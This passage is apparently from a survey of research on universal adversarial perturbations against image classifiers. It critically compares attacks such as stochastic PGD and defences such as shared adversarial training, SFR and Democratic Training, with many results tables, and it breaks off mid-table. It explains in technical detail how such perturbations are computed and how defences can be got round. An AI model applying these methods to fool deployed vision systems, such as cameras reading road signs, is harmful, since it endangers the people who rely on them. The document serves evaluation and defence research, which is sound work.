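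Shafahi and colleagues attacked one undefended CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, using the same loss and norm bound but different methods for updating the perturbation. Plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.6%, while three stronger methods reduced it to between 13.1% and 13.8%. An evaluator using the plain method would have overestimated the network's robustness by about 29 percentage points. The original universal attack was also weaker than their gradient attack. After ten passes over the same 5,000 images, undefended Inception-V1, an ImageNet network, still had 40.7% accuracy under the original attack, compared with 19.8% under the gradient attack.

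### Stochastic gradient search with a capped loss

Mummadi and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the retrained network, including its weights and gradients. The attacker also has images of the same kind as those under attack, but not the images themselves. The attack is stochastic projected gradient descent (stochastic PGD), which despite its name climbs towards a higher loss. It starts from a random pattern within the norm bound and repeats the update

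$$v \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal S}\Big[v+\alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L_{\text{adv}}(x_i+v,y_i)\Big)\Big].$$

At each step, stochastic PGD draws a new batch of $m$ images and averages the gradients, which show how changing each pixel value would affect the loss. It then moves every value in the pattern up or down by $\alpha_k$, whichever raises the average loss, and clips the result to the norm bound (the operation $\Pi_{\mathcal S}$). The steps shrink during the search, and in the CIFAR10 tests they went from about a tenth of the norm bound to less than a thousandth. Unlike the original attack, stochastic PGD does not need a DeepFool search for each image.

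The usual training loss, cross-entropy, works badly here. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, so it has no upper limit. For example, one pattern might lower the correct label's probability to 0.0001 on one of ten images and leave it at 0.9 on the other nine. A second pattern might fool the network on five of the images, lowering the probability to 0.2, and leave it at 0.9 on the rest. The average loss is 1.02 for the first pattern and 0.86 for the second, so maximizing the average loss would favour the pattern that fools one image over the one that fools five.

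Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap the loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\min\{L(x,y),\,-\log 0.2\}.$$

Once the correct label's probability has fallen to 0.2, lowering it further does not increase the loss. In the example, the first pattern's average loss drops to 0.26, while the second's is still 0.86. Shafahi and colleagues proposed a similar cap at about the same time. They found that a cap of 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001, made the attack on the ImageNet network Inception-V3 more successful.

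The tighter cap may have a drawback when there are many classes. With 200 classes, an image can still be classified correctly when its label has a probability of 0.15, as long as every other label has less. Pushing such an image further does not increase the capped loss, so the attack is not optimised to do it. This could make networks seem somewhat more robust than they are, especially those with low confidence.

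### Robustness as a smallest size

Most earlier tests fixed the norm bound and measured how many images the perturbation fooled. Mummadi and colleagues fix the error rate and search for the smallest perturbation that reaches it. If $\mathcal S_\xi$ is the set of perturbations that change no pixel value by more than $\xi$, and $t$ is the chosen error rate, the robustness is

$$\xi^*(t)=\min\{\xi : \rho_{\text{uni}}(\mathcal S_\xi)\ge t\}.$$

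For image classification they set $t$ to 75%. This is an error rate against the true labels, not a fooling ratio.

The two kinds of score can rank the same networks differently, as these invented error rates show:

| Largest change per pixel value | Error rate of network P | Error rate of network Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 30% | 40% |
| 20 | 75% | 55% |
| 30 | 95% | 75% |

At the usual bound of 10, P is better than Q. But Q is better when measured by the smallest perturbation size that causes 75% errors, which is 30 for Q and 20 for P. This measure is useful because it does not depend on an arbitrary bound and shows whether an effective attack has to be visible. However, it does not give the accuracy at smaller sizes. A network that reaches 75% errors at a size of 25 could have an error rate of 30% or 70% at a size of 10.

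Nobody can compute $\xi^*$ exactly, so Mummadi and colleagues estimate it with a binary search between 0 and 255. They run the attack at the midpoint, continue in the lower half if it reaches 75% errors and in the upper half otherwise, and repeat this ten times. This narrows the size to about a quarter of one pixel level. The result is an upper limit on the true robustness, because a better attack might have succeeded with a smaller perturbation. A single failed run of the attack can also raise the estimate considerably. If the attack succeeds at 127.5 but fails by chance at 63.75, the search never tests sizes below 63.75.

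Some of the results are erratic. On the ImageNet subset, a network that Mummadi and colleagues trained against perturbations of size 6 scored 23.9, while one trained in the same way at size 10 scored only 13.9. They report one score for each setting, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the search for perturbations.

### Shared adversarial training and its results

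The defence under test was shared adversarial training. Standard adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each image in a mini-batch. Mummadi and colleagues instead divide the mini-batch into groups, compute one perturbation per group in a few gradient steps, and train the network on the perturbed images. Larger groups make these perturbations more like universal ones. The perturbations are recomputed at every training step, so the network cannot simply memorise them.

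The researchers trained networks with many settings to find the best combinations of clean accuracy and robustness. They used CIFAR10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest size found for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet20 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet20 | Shared, groups of 64 | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet20 | Shared, groups of 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
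| ImageNet subset, WRN-50-2 | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet subset, WRN-50-2 | Shared, groups of 32 | 77.4% | 15.0 |
| ImageNet subset, WRN-50-2 | Shared, groups of 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |

On both datasets, retraining roughly tripled robustness when it lowered clean accuracy by three to five points, and increased robustness by at least half when clean accuracy barely changed. On ImageNet, a perturbation smaller than the usual bound of 10 raised the undefended network's error rate to 75%, whereas the attack needed a clearly visible pattern to reach that rate on the most robust network in the table. The undefended network put almost all perturbed images into the same wrong class, while the retrained networks spread them over many more classes.

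The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The CIFAR10 score of 44.1 is one of the best from 36 combinations of settings, and choosing the best of many noisy results tends to favour lucky ones. A neighbouring setting with slightly higher clean accuracy scored 37.6. The researchers also measured errors on only 512 CIFAR10 test images, which gives a margin of almost four percentage points either side of an error rate of 75%.

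Standard adversarial training was surprisingly robust to universal perturbations, scoring only about 5 points lower than shared training at the same clean accuracy on CIFAR10. This is partly because a network with a low adversarial risk must also have a low universal risk.

Mummadi and colleagues also retrained CIFAR10 networks on pools of perturbations, using the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and a looser version of the method of Pérolat and colleagues. Against stochastic PGD, both methods did worse than every form of adversarial training in the comparison, and each pass over the training data took more than 16 times as long. When Mummadi and colleagues repeated the test with the original universal attack at a fixed size of 20, shared training with groups of 64 again did best, so its advantage does not depend on a single attack or way of scoring.

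The third experiment used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network has to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The clean score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together. In the targeted attack, the perturbation had to make the network's output match a specific other street scene on more than 95% of pixels.

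| Training | Clean IoU | Targeted universal attack | Untargeted universal attack | Targeted attack on single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3% | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Standard adversarial | about 45% | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Shared, groups of 5 | about 45% | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

The last three columns give the smallest size that the search found. Shared training was almost twice as robust as standard adversarial training against universal perturbations, but only about half as robust against attacks on single images. Mummadi and colleagues suggest this is because a universal perturbation can only add features, while an attacker who knows the image can also erase existing ones, such as the edges of a particular windowsill. Shared training would then mostly teach the network to resist added features.

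The test used only 16 images, though each has about half a million pixels. Results for perturbation sizes above 100 are also hard to interpret, because perturbations that large mostly replace the photograph. On CIFAR10, some of the larger patterns completely hid a cat, and the researchers concede that a person could not have classified the image either, so a higher score on such images is weak evidence about the network.

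### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues reduce training time by keeping a single perturbation throughout. For each mini-batch, they update the network's weights to reduce the loss and then update the perturbation once to increase it. This method, universal adversarial training, takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version updates both from the same gradient calculation and adds almost no time. Mummadi and colleagues doubted whether a perturbation that changes so gradually can remain effective as the network changes.

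Shafahi and colleagues tested each finished network with a new perturbation computed by their gradient attack. They reported accuracy instead of the fooling ratio. They let each pixel value change by at most 8 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, the same limits as in training.

| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under recomputed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
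| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Adversarial, one step per image | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Adversarial, seven steps per image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | Universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% |

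The retrained AlexNet kept about 85% of its clean accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on clean images fell by seven points. The low-cost version had nearly the same clean accuracy but did much worse against the new perturbation. Reusing the perturbation from its training might well have missed this. The choice of attack also mattered on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the original universal attack was 93.3%, barely below clean accuracy.

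These results are strong, but the test includes no perturbations larger than those used in training, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as they grow. An average over all classes can also hide the fact that some are less protected than others. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* that a universal perturbation does not affect all classes equally, and that training against a single one leaves some classes less robust than others. They train with a separate perturbation for each class, and report better clean accuracy and robustness. Listing accuracy by class would show which classes any defence protects least.

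### A game between attacker and classifier

Pérolat and colleagues treat training as a repeated game. In each round, the classifier trains on the clean images and on copies altered by every perturbation found so far, and the attacker then computes a new perturbation against the updated classifier. The researchers measure accuracy under this new perturbation before adding it to the training set. They therefore always test with a recomputed perturbation, and can follow robustness throughout training without a separate evaluation.

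The attack is a gradient search like the other two, but without a cap on the loss. The perturbation limits were unusually large, at 16 per pixel value for CIFAR10 and 24 for ImageNet, with 8 for CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Pérolat and colleagues present the accuracies as curves. On CIFAR100, accuracy under the newest perturbation almost matched clean accuracy. On CIFAR10, their method had slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, but it was the only one of the three methods, including standard adversarial training, to provide any robustness.

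That last result conflicts with the findings of Mummadi and colleagues. In their CIFAR10 tests, even networks given standard adversarial training at a size of only 2 did not reach a 75% error rate until the perturbation size was at least 28, well above 16. Pérolat and colleagues attribute their result to the large perturbations in their test. That explanation fits the results of Shafahi and colleagues, who found standard adversarial training effective at a size of 8, but it does not explain the results of Mummadi and colleagues at larger sizes.

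The two groups used different networks and different scores, and a network can have a low accuracy at size 16 without reaching 75% errors. They also used very different amounts of computation to search for perturbations. At each size on CIFAR10, Mummadi and colleagues ran 200 steps on batches of 16 images, or 3,200 image gradients. Pérolat and colleagues list 20,000 steps on batches of 100, or two million image gradients. Some of the robustness that Mummadi and colleagues measured may therefore disappear under a longer search. Running the longer attack on their retrained networks would show how much.

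## 2020: new attacks, larger perturbations and attackers who know the defence

By 2019, researchers mainly tested add-on defences with perturbations computed in advance, and tested retrained networks with recomputed perturbations. In a 2020 CVPR paper, Borkar and colleagues ran both kinds of test on one defence, selective feature regeneration (SFR). They also tried larger perturbations and six attack methods that they had not used to train SFR. SFR had the best score in nearly every comparison, although several were less fair than they appear.

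### How SFR repairs features

A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters to its input, and each filter produces a map of intermediate values called activations. A universal perturbation disturbs some of these maps much more than others. If $W$ holds a filter's weights and $r$ is the change in the filter's input, the change $e$ in its output satisfies

$$\|e\|_\infty \le \|W\|_1\,\|r\|_\infty ,$$

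where $\|W\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, if that sum is 20, changes of up to 10 in the input can shift the output by at most 200. Borkar and colleagues rank the filters in each layer by $\|W\|_1$ and treat the top half as vulnerable.

The bound limits only the absolute size of the disturbance, and a filter with large weights also responds more strongly to the photograph. A small experiment supports the ranking more directly. The researchers perturbed 1,000 training images, one per class, and masked the disturbance in the top half of the first layer's filters. CaffeNet's accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.56, close to the 0.58 it reached on clean images. GoogLeNet and VGG-16 recovered almost as fully.

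Masking the disturbance exactly requires the clean image, which a real defence does not have. SFR therefore trains small "regeneration units", each with four convolutional layers, to estimate the clean activations from the disturbed ones. Each unit regenerates the vulnerable half of one layer's feature maps and leaves the other half unchanged. SFR adds at most six units to a network and keeps the original weights fixed. It trains the units on clean and perturbed images with their true labels, whereas the PRN was trained to reproduce the undefended network's labels.

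Borkar and colleagues chose the limit of six units by comparing restoration accuracies on the ImageNet validation set. Two units were enough for GoogLeNet to reach 97%, but VGG-16's accuracy rose from 91% with two units to 96.2% with six, then dropped slightly with more. The final scores come from the same validation images, so this choice may have raised SFR's scores slightly.

### What changed from the 2018 protocol

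Borkar and colleagues kept Akhtar and colleagues' main rules. They tested each network with five perturbations from the original universal attack, required a fooling ratio of at least 0.8, and capped the normalised inner product between perturbations at 0.15 to keep them distinct. Their main score was again restoration accuracy, measured on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images.

The SFR paper reported tests on all 50,000 validation images instead of 10,000, and on five networks instead of three. It also reported the score of each undefended network, which the 2018 paper had left out. SFR has no detector, so every image passes through the regeneration units.

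For training, they computed 25 perturbations per network and mixed them into 2,000 synthetic ones. The mixing starts from a blank pattern $s$ and repeats the update

$$s \leftarrow \alpha v+(1-\alpha)s ,$$

where $v$ is a randomly chosen original and $\alpha$ a random number between 0 and 1. It stops once the ℓ2 norm of $s$ exceeds the smallest ℓ2 norm among the originals. Because $s$ is always a weighted average of patterns within the ℓ∞ bound, it stays within the bound too.

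This rule leaves very little room for variety, because averaging patterns that point in different directions shortens them. Let the originals have weights $w_i$ in the mixture, adding up to at most 1, and let $N$ be the largest ℓ2 norm among them. If the originals satisfy the cap of 0.15, then

$$\|s\|_2^2 \le N^2\Big(0.15+0.85\sum_i w_i^2\Big).$$

If the smallest norm is 3% below the largest, the mixture can pass the stopping test only when one original has a weight of at least 0.96. With a 10% difference, the weight must still be at least 0.87. If the researchers' program followed the printed procedure, most of the 2,000 synthetic perturbations were near-copies of the 25 originals. The paper recommends the procedure for both norms, but it would never stop for ℓ2 perturbations that all have norm exactly 2,000.

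This weakness affects only the training data. The attack produced the five test perturbations directly, so if SFR defends well against them, it has generalised from about 25 patterns.

### Held-out perturbations on five networks

The table gives restoration accuracies against ℓ∞ perturbations with the usual bound of 10. Pixel deflection, one of the competing defences, moves some pixels at random within their neighbourhood and then smooths the image.

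| Network | Undefended | PRN with detector | Pixel deflection | SFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.596 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.976 |
| VGG-F | 0.628 | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.967 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.691 | 0.964 | 0.884 | 0.970 |
| VGG-16 | 0.681 | 0.690 | 0.818 | 0.963 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.670 | 0.834 | 0.845 | 0.982 |

Without the undefended scores, some defences could look more effective than they were. The PRN raised VGG-16's score only from 0.681 to 0.690, and JPEG compression lowered CaffeNet's from 0.596 to 0.554, presumably because it reduced accuracy on clean images more than it raised accuracy on perturbed ones.

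SFR seems to reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly. Borkar and colleagues do not list this accuracy, but it can be estimated from the restoration scores and the accuracies under attack. For CaffeNet it is about 0.56, almost the same as without SFR. The largest loss is about two percentage points, on VGG-16.

The PRN's scores come from more than one source. Those for CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet exactly match the 2018 results of Akhtar and colleagues, so Borkar and colleagues almost certainly copied them. The perturbations and images behind these scores are therefore different from those used for SFR, and SFR's 0.6-point lead on GoogLeNet could easily be due to the change of test set.

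The 2018 paper did not cover VGG-16 or ResNet-152, and Borkar and colleagues do not explain who trained the PRN for these networks, or on what. The score of 0.690 is suspiciously low. Against ℓ2 perturbations, the PRN scored 0.834 on VGG-16, although it had supposedly trained only on ℓ∞ ones. On the three networks from 2018, changing the norm changed the score by at most about three points. The PRN may have been trained for another network, which could explain the low score. In 2018, PRNs often worked well on networks they were not trained for, but some of these transfers, mainly with PRNs trained for GoogLeNet, gave much lower scores.

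SFR's scores fell more when the norm changed. Trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations and tested on ℓ2 ones, SFR scored 0.964 on CaffeNet, but only 0.912 on GoogLeNet and 0.876 on VGG-16. The PRN with its detector scored higher on GoogLeNet, at 0.975.

### Perturbations from other networks

In the "white-box" tests of Borkar and colleagues, the perturbation comes from the protected network without SFR. In their "black-box" tests, it comes from a different undefended network. The black-box tests are easier for undefended networks, but with SFR in place they are often harder, as these accuracies show.

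| Classifier | Clean, undefended | Own perturbation: undefended | Own perturbation: with SFR | VGG-16's perturbation: undefended | VGG-16's perturbation: with SFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.564 | 0.109 | 0.542 | 0.431 | 0.457 |
| VGG-F | 0.584 | 0.150 | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.492 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.686 | 0.260 | 0.653 | 0.472 | 0.637 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | 0.270 | 0.761 | 0.626 | 0.763 |

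SFR restored about 95% of the accuracy that CaffeNet lost to a perturbation computed for CaffeNet, but only about 20% of the accuracy it lost to one computed for VGG-16. An attacker without access to CaffeNet or SFR could therefore use the VGG-16 perturbation to reduce the defended CaffeNet's accuracy to 45.7%. For four of the five defended networks, the most damaging perturbation tested was computed for another network.

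This is probably because SFR trained on perturbations for the network it protects and learned to remove their particular patterns. The attacks in its "white-box" test would then be the ones most like its training data. Borkar and colleagues conclude that SFR generalises to attacks built for other networks. It did help in every case, but on CaffeNet and VGG-F it often left much of the damage in place.

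### Larger perturbations

An attacker can exceed the bound that the defender trained on. Borkar and colleagues trained SFR at an ℓ∞ bound of 10 and measured its restoration accuracy on CaffeNet at bounds of up to 25, where they concede that the perturbation is no longer invisible.

| ℓ∞ bound | Undefended | PRN | Pixel deflection | SFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.976 |
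| 15 | 0.543 | 0.603 | 0.616 | 0.952 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.555 | 0.549 | 0.896 |
| 25 | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.854 |

At a bound of 25, the PRN performs almost the same as no defence. SFR's 0.854 means that CaffeNet still correctly classified roughly 70% of the perturbed images whose clean versions it classified correctly, compared with about 4% for the undefended network.

Some of the PRN's sudden drop between 10 and 15 could come from differences between the 2018 set-up and the new one. Its score at 10 matches the 2018 paper, but Akhtar and colleagues never tested a bound of 15, so the later scores must be new measurements. Running the PRN at a bound of 10 in the new set-up would have shown whether the set-up mattered. Pixel deflection also drops steeply, however, so a real collapse is plausible.

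This table shows how the damage grows with the size of the perturbation, while the smallest-size measure that Mummadi and colleagues used gives one number per network. But Borkar and colleagues computed the perturbations on the undefended network, and they do not say whether they computed a new one for each bound or enlarged an old one. An attacker who optimised a perturbation of size 25 against SFR would presumably do more damage.

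### Six unfamiliar attacks

Until this point, all the test perturbations came from the original universal attack, which had also supplied SFR's training data. Borkar and colleagues then used six other methods without retraining SFR:

- Fast Feature Fool, which needs no images and searches for a pattern that strongly activates the network's layers
- NAG, a generative network that learns to produce many different perturbations
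- Singular Fool, which builds perturbations from singular vectors
- GAP, another generative method
- G-UAP, the successor to Fast Feature Fool, which its developers had already tried on the PRN
- stochastic PGD, the gradient search of Mummadi and colleagues

They ran each attack on only one undefended network, CaffeNet or ResNet-152, and again report restoration accuracy.

| Attack | Network | Undefended | PRN | Pixel deflection | SFR |
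|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | CaffeNet | 0.645 | 0.729 | 0.847 | 0.941 |
| NAG | CaffeNet | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| Singular Fool | CaffeNet | 0.815 | 0.732 | 0.871 | 0.914 |
| GAP | ResNet-152 | 0.640 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.922 |
| G-UAP | ResNet-152 | 0.726 | 0.777 | 0.807 | 0.914 |
| Stochastic PGD | ResNet-152 | 0.671 | 0.823 | 0.890 | 0.976 |

On NAG and Singular Fool, the PRN scored lower than the undefended network. The comparison omits the PRN's detector, which might have left some of the images uncorrected. But Akhtar and colleagues had trained the PRN on 40,000 of the 50,000 validation images. If Borkar and colleagues used that PRN here, it had already been trained on most of the test images, which should have raised its score.

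The six attacks also differ in strength. Under Singular Fool, undefended CaffeNet kept about 63% of its clean accuracy. If the perturbation had changed 80% of the predicted labels and still left accuracy that high, it would have had to correct more than a third of the network's mistakes, which is very unlikely. The minimum fooling ratio of 0.8 evidently did not apply to this test. Because Singular Fool is the weaker attack, SFR's 0.914 against it is less impressive than its 0.922 against GAP.

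SFR's weakest result was on CaffeNet against NAG's perturbation. SFR lost about 4% of CaffeNet's correct answers under held-out perturbations from the original attack, and about 31% under NAG's. NAG's perturbation did far more damage than the original attack to the defended network (0.840 against 0.976). This cannot be because NAG is a stronger attack in general, since it did less damage than the original attack to undefended CaffeNet (0.670 against 0.596).

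A held-out perturbation from a known method is a weaker test than one from a different algorithm. It tends to share textures with the training perturbations, which the defence has learned to remove, whereas a different algorithm may produce patterns the defence was not trained to remove.

The PRN tests in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* show the same reversal. On undefended GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed without images changed 58.6% of the labels, compared with 78.5% for the original attack. With the PRN in place, the perturbation computed without images changed 31.3%, compared with 21.4% for the original attack.

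Whether an attack is unfamiliar depends on the defence, however. Borkar and colleagues also compared SFR with adversarially trained versions of ResNet-152 released by other researchers. These networks had been trained on a separate perturbation for each image, so their training had not included even the original universal attack. The network with standard adversarial training scored between 0.775 and 0.778 on every attack, and a version with added denoising layers scored between 0.813 and 0.819.

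Such constant scores suggest that universal perturbations barely affected these networks, and that they lost points mainly because adversarial training had reduced their accuracy on clean images. In exchange, the training gave them protection against attacks on single images, which none of these tests measure. SFR's lead of more than ten points is a real advantage for someone concerned only with universal perturbations, but it is little evidence of which network is more robust in general.

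### Recomputed perturbations on CaffeNet

Borkar and colleagues tested what they call a secondary attack, in which the attacker has full access to the defended system, including the gradients of the regeneration units. They ran the original universal attack on CaffeNet with an ℓ∞ bound of 10 and a target fooling ratio of 0.85. On the undefended network, the attack reached the target in fewer than two passes over its images and eventually reached about 0.90. On the PRN, it reached 0.81 after one pass and 0.87 in the end.

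On SFR the attack never reached its target. The fooling ratio after different numbers of passes was:

| Passes | 1 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling ratio on SFR | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

An evaluator who stopped after ten passes would have reported 0.29 and missed almost a third of the damage. The long plateau is good evidence that this attack could do no better, though another algorithm might do more damage.

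The paper describes SFR's 0.42 as "48% lower" than the PRN's 0.87, but it is 45 percentage points, or 52%, lower. The 48 could be the share that remains, since 0.42 is 48% of 0.87. It could also be the gap in percentage points between SFR and the undefended network's 0.90, in which case the researchers named the wrong comparison.

A more serious problem is that Borkar and colleagues had trained SFR further on perturbations computed against SFR itself before this test, while the PRN had no such training. They do not report how SFR performed before the extra rounds, so nobody can tell how much of its advantage comes from repairing features and how much from the additional training. A fair comparison would have given both defences this kind of training, or neither.

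The extra training may not be enough on its own. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeatedly retrained VGG-F on perturbations computed against it, the attack still changed 76% to 80% of the labels. SFR's 0.42 is far better, even allowing for the different network. But Borkar and colleagues do not say how many rounds SFR needed or how much they lowered clean accuracy. They describe the extra rounds as an optional step after normal training, so the 0.976 against held-out perturbations and the 0.42 against recomputed ones may come from different versions of the defence.

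The two scores also use different scales. Accuracy cannot be calculated from a fooling ratio of 0.42, and this test gives no restoration accuracy for SFR. It does show that a single pattern within the usual bound could change 42% of the defended network's predictions. The tests with held-out perturbations had not indicated that such a pattern existed.

### Recomputed perturbations on ResNet-152

Borkar and colleagues attacked ResNet-152 using stochastic PGD with access to the gradients of both the network and the defence, and reported accuracy. Without a defence, ResNet-152 has a clean accuracy of 0.79.

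| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.270 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.635 |
| Adversarial training with denoising layers | 0.641 |
| High-level guided denoiser | 0.689 |
| Shared adversarial training | 0.727 (copied) |
| SFR | 0.731 |

SFR was again specially trained, this time on stochastic PGD perturbations computed against both the network and SFR. The attack's perturbations were therefore recomputed, but with a method SFR had been trained on. No test gave the attacker full access and also used an attack method absent from SFR's training.

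The search also appears to have been weak. The guided denoiser, like the PRN, cleans the image before classification. Its restoration accuracy was 0.932 against a stochastic PGD perturbation computed without knowledge of the denoiser, which implies an accuracy of about 0.68 on perturbed images if the denoiser did not reduce clean accuracy. When the attacker had full access, accuracy on perturbed images was 0.689. Knowing the denoiser's gradients therefore helped the attacker little or not at all, whereas the same kind of knowledge was enough to defeat the PRN on CaffeNet.

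Borkar and colleagues say they used the attack set-up of Mummadi and colleagues. On ImageNet, that set-up takes only 20 steps, though each step averages the gradients of 10,000 images. Repeating the test with more steps, as in the 600-pass attack on CaffeNet, would show whether the denoiser and SFR are as robust as they appear.

The table's score of 0.635 for standard adversarial training also looks odd. The attacker in that test had full access and perturbed every image, so accuracy should be no higher than the average over clean and perturbed images in the test with the transferred version of the attack. That average is 0.61, which corresponds to the reported restoration accuracy of 0.775. The two tests must have differed in some way that the paper does not mention.

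Borkar and colleagues had no code for shared adversarial training, so they copied its figure, 0.727, from a paper by Mummadi and colleagues. The only matching number in that paper is 72.74%, which is the accuracy of a different network, WRN-50-2, on clean images from a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes instead of 1,000. If this is the source, the 0.727 does not measure robustness, and SFR's lead of 0.4 points over shared adversarial training is meaningless.

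### Knowing the method but not the weights

An attacker who has read the SFR paper but cannot obtain the defended network could build a similar one and attack that. Borkar and colleagues simulated this by computing perturbations on SFR-protected versions of CaffeNet and ResNet-152 and adding them to images fed to three other protected networks. The scores are restoration accuracies, shown with each network's result on ordinary held-out perturbations for comparison.

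| Protected network under attack | Perturbation from protected CaffeNet | Perturbation from protected ResNet-152 | Ordinary held-out perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 0.906 | 0.889 | 0.967 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| VGG-16 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.963 |

All six transferred perturbations did more damage than the ordinary ones, although the attacker had no access to the network being attacked. On VGG-F, the score of 0.889 means the network lost about a fifth of its correct answers on perturbed images.

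Borkar and colleagues conclude that SFR "successfully breaks attack transferability". The scores are high, but they are reported without undefended scores for comparison, so it is unclear how strong these perturbations were. If the attack on protected CaffeNet did as badly as the one that stalled at 0.42, its perturbations may have been too weak to fool any network well. The test also omits the attacker's best option, which is to train a second copy of SFR for the same network and compute the perturbation on that copy. An attacker targeting a public network such as VGG-16 would have no reason to start from a different one.

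## From 2021: scoring defences against targeted perturbations

The fooling ratio counts every changed label, but some attackers want one particular label. Someone who tampers with a car's camera might want the car to read every road sign as a speed limit of 100. Sun and colleagues designed their 2025 defence, Democratic Training, mainly to resist such targeted perturbations. They score it in two ways, and a defence can be excellent on one score but mediocre on the other.

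### Success rate and adversarial accuracy

Let $X$ be the test images, $X_t$ those that really belong to the target class $t$, and $y_x$ the true label of image $x$. The two scores for a perturbation $v$ are

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{|\{x\in X\setminus X_t : k(x+v)=t\}|}{|X\setminus X_t|},\qquad \text{adversarial accuracy}=\frac{|\{x\in X : k(x+v)=y_x\}|}{|X|}.$$

The success rate is the share of images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all perturbed images that the network still labels correctly.

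A perturbed image from a class other than the target can get its correct label, the target label or some other wrong label. Neither score directly counts the other wrong labels. When Sun and colleagues tested SFR, the 2020 defence that repairs vulnerable features, the attack's success rate was only 1.1%, but adversarial accuracy was 46.8%. About half of the images therefore got a wrong label other than the target. An attacker who only wanted mistakes would have done well, even though the attack nearly always failed to produce the target label.

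Adversarial accuracy alone is not enough either, because it counts all mistakes equally. If a network misclassifies 40% of perturbed images, a targeted attacker cares a great deal whether those images are all assigned to the chosen class or spread over hundreds of others.

The two scores also have different denominators, which matters when there are few classes but has a negligible effect with 1,000. Sun and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network had a success rate of 93.3% and an adversarial accuracy of 15.4%. These add up to more than 100% because a tenth of CIFAR-10 images already belong to the target class, and the network can label those correctly even if the attack works perfectly.

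### How Democratic Training works

Democratic Training is based on an observation about the hidden layers of a network. Sun and colleagues convert a layer's activations into positive numbers $p_1,\dots,p_d$ that add up to 1, and compute their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{d}p_j\log p_j .$$

Entropy is highest when all units are equally active and low when a few dominate. For four equally active units it is 1.39, but if one unit has 0.97 of the total activity and the others have 0.01 each, it is 0.17. The researchers found that images with a targeted universal perturbation had abnormally low entropy in the deeper layers of the networks they studied. They infer that a few features from the perturbation dominated the decision.

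The defence creates its own low-entropy images and trains the network to classify them correctly. It starts from a small set of clean images and changes each one in several gradient steps, within the norm bound, to lower the entropy of a deep layer. It then fine-tunes the network on both versions, minimising

$$\alpha\,L(\text{low-entropy image})+(1-\alpha)\,L(\text{clean image}),$$

where $L$ is the usual training loss and $\alpha$ sets the balance between robustness and clean accuracy.

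The defence is trained without universal perturbations, so near-copies of training perturbations cannot end up in the test, a problem the inner-product cap was meant to prevent in 2018. Sun and colleagues set no rule for keeping their perturbations distinct. Such a rule would still have helped check that the test perturbations differed from one another, although each was aimed at its own target class.

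### Seven networks and eight targets

Sun and colleagues used Democratic Training to repair seven networks trained on five datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, Caltech101 (everyday objects), EuroSAT (satellite images) and ASL Alphabet (hand signs). For each network, they picked eight target classes at random and computed a perturbation for each class with DF-UAP, an attack from 2020. On average, the repair cut the attack's success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised adversarial accuracy from 12.6% to 69.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

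A model with a low average attack success rate over eight targets can still be vulnerable on one of them, but the average limits how high that target's rate can be. The repaired ImageNet ResNet50 averaged 0.2%, so no single target can have exceeded about 2%. VGG19 averaged 7.7%, so one target could have reached about 60% if the other seven were near zero. An attacker who can choose the target would look for such a class.

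The researchers also tried four other attacks on six of the networks, leaving out CIFAR-10. The attacks were the stochastic PGD of Mummadi and colleagues, the generative method GAP, a newer gradient attack called SGA, and LaVAN, which concentrates its noise in 2% of the image. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | Adversarial accuracy before | Adversarial accuracy after |
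|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic PGD | 49.7 | 0.9 | 27.3 | 73.4 |
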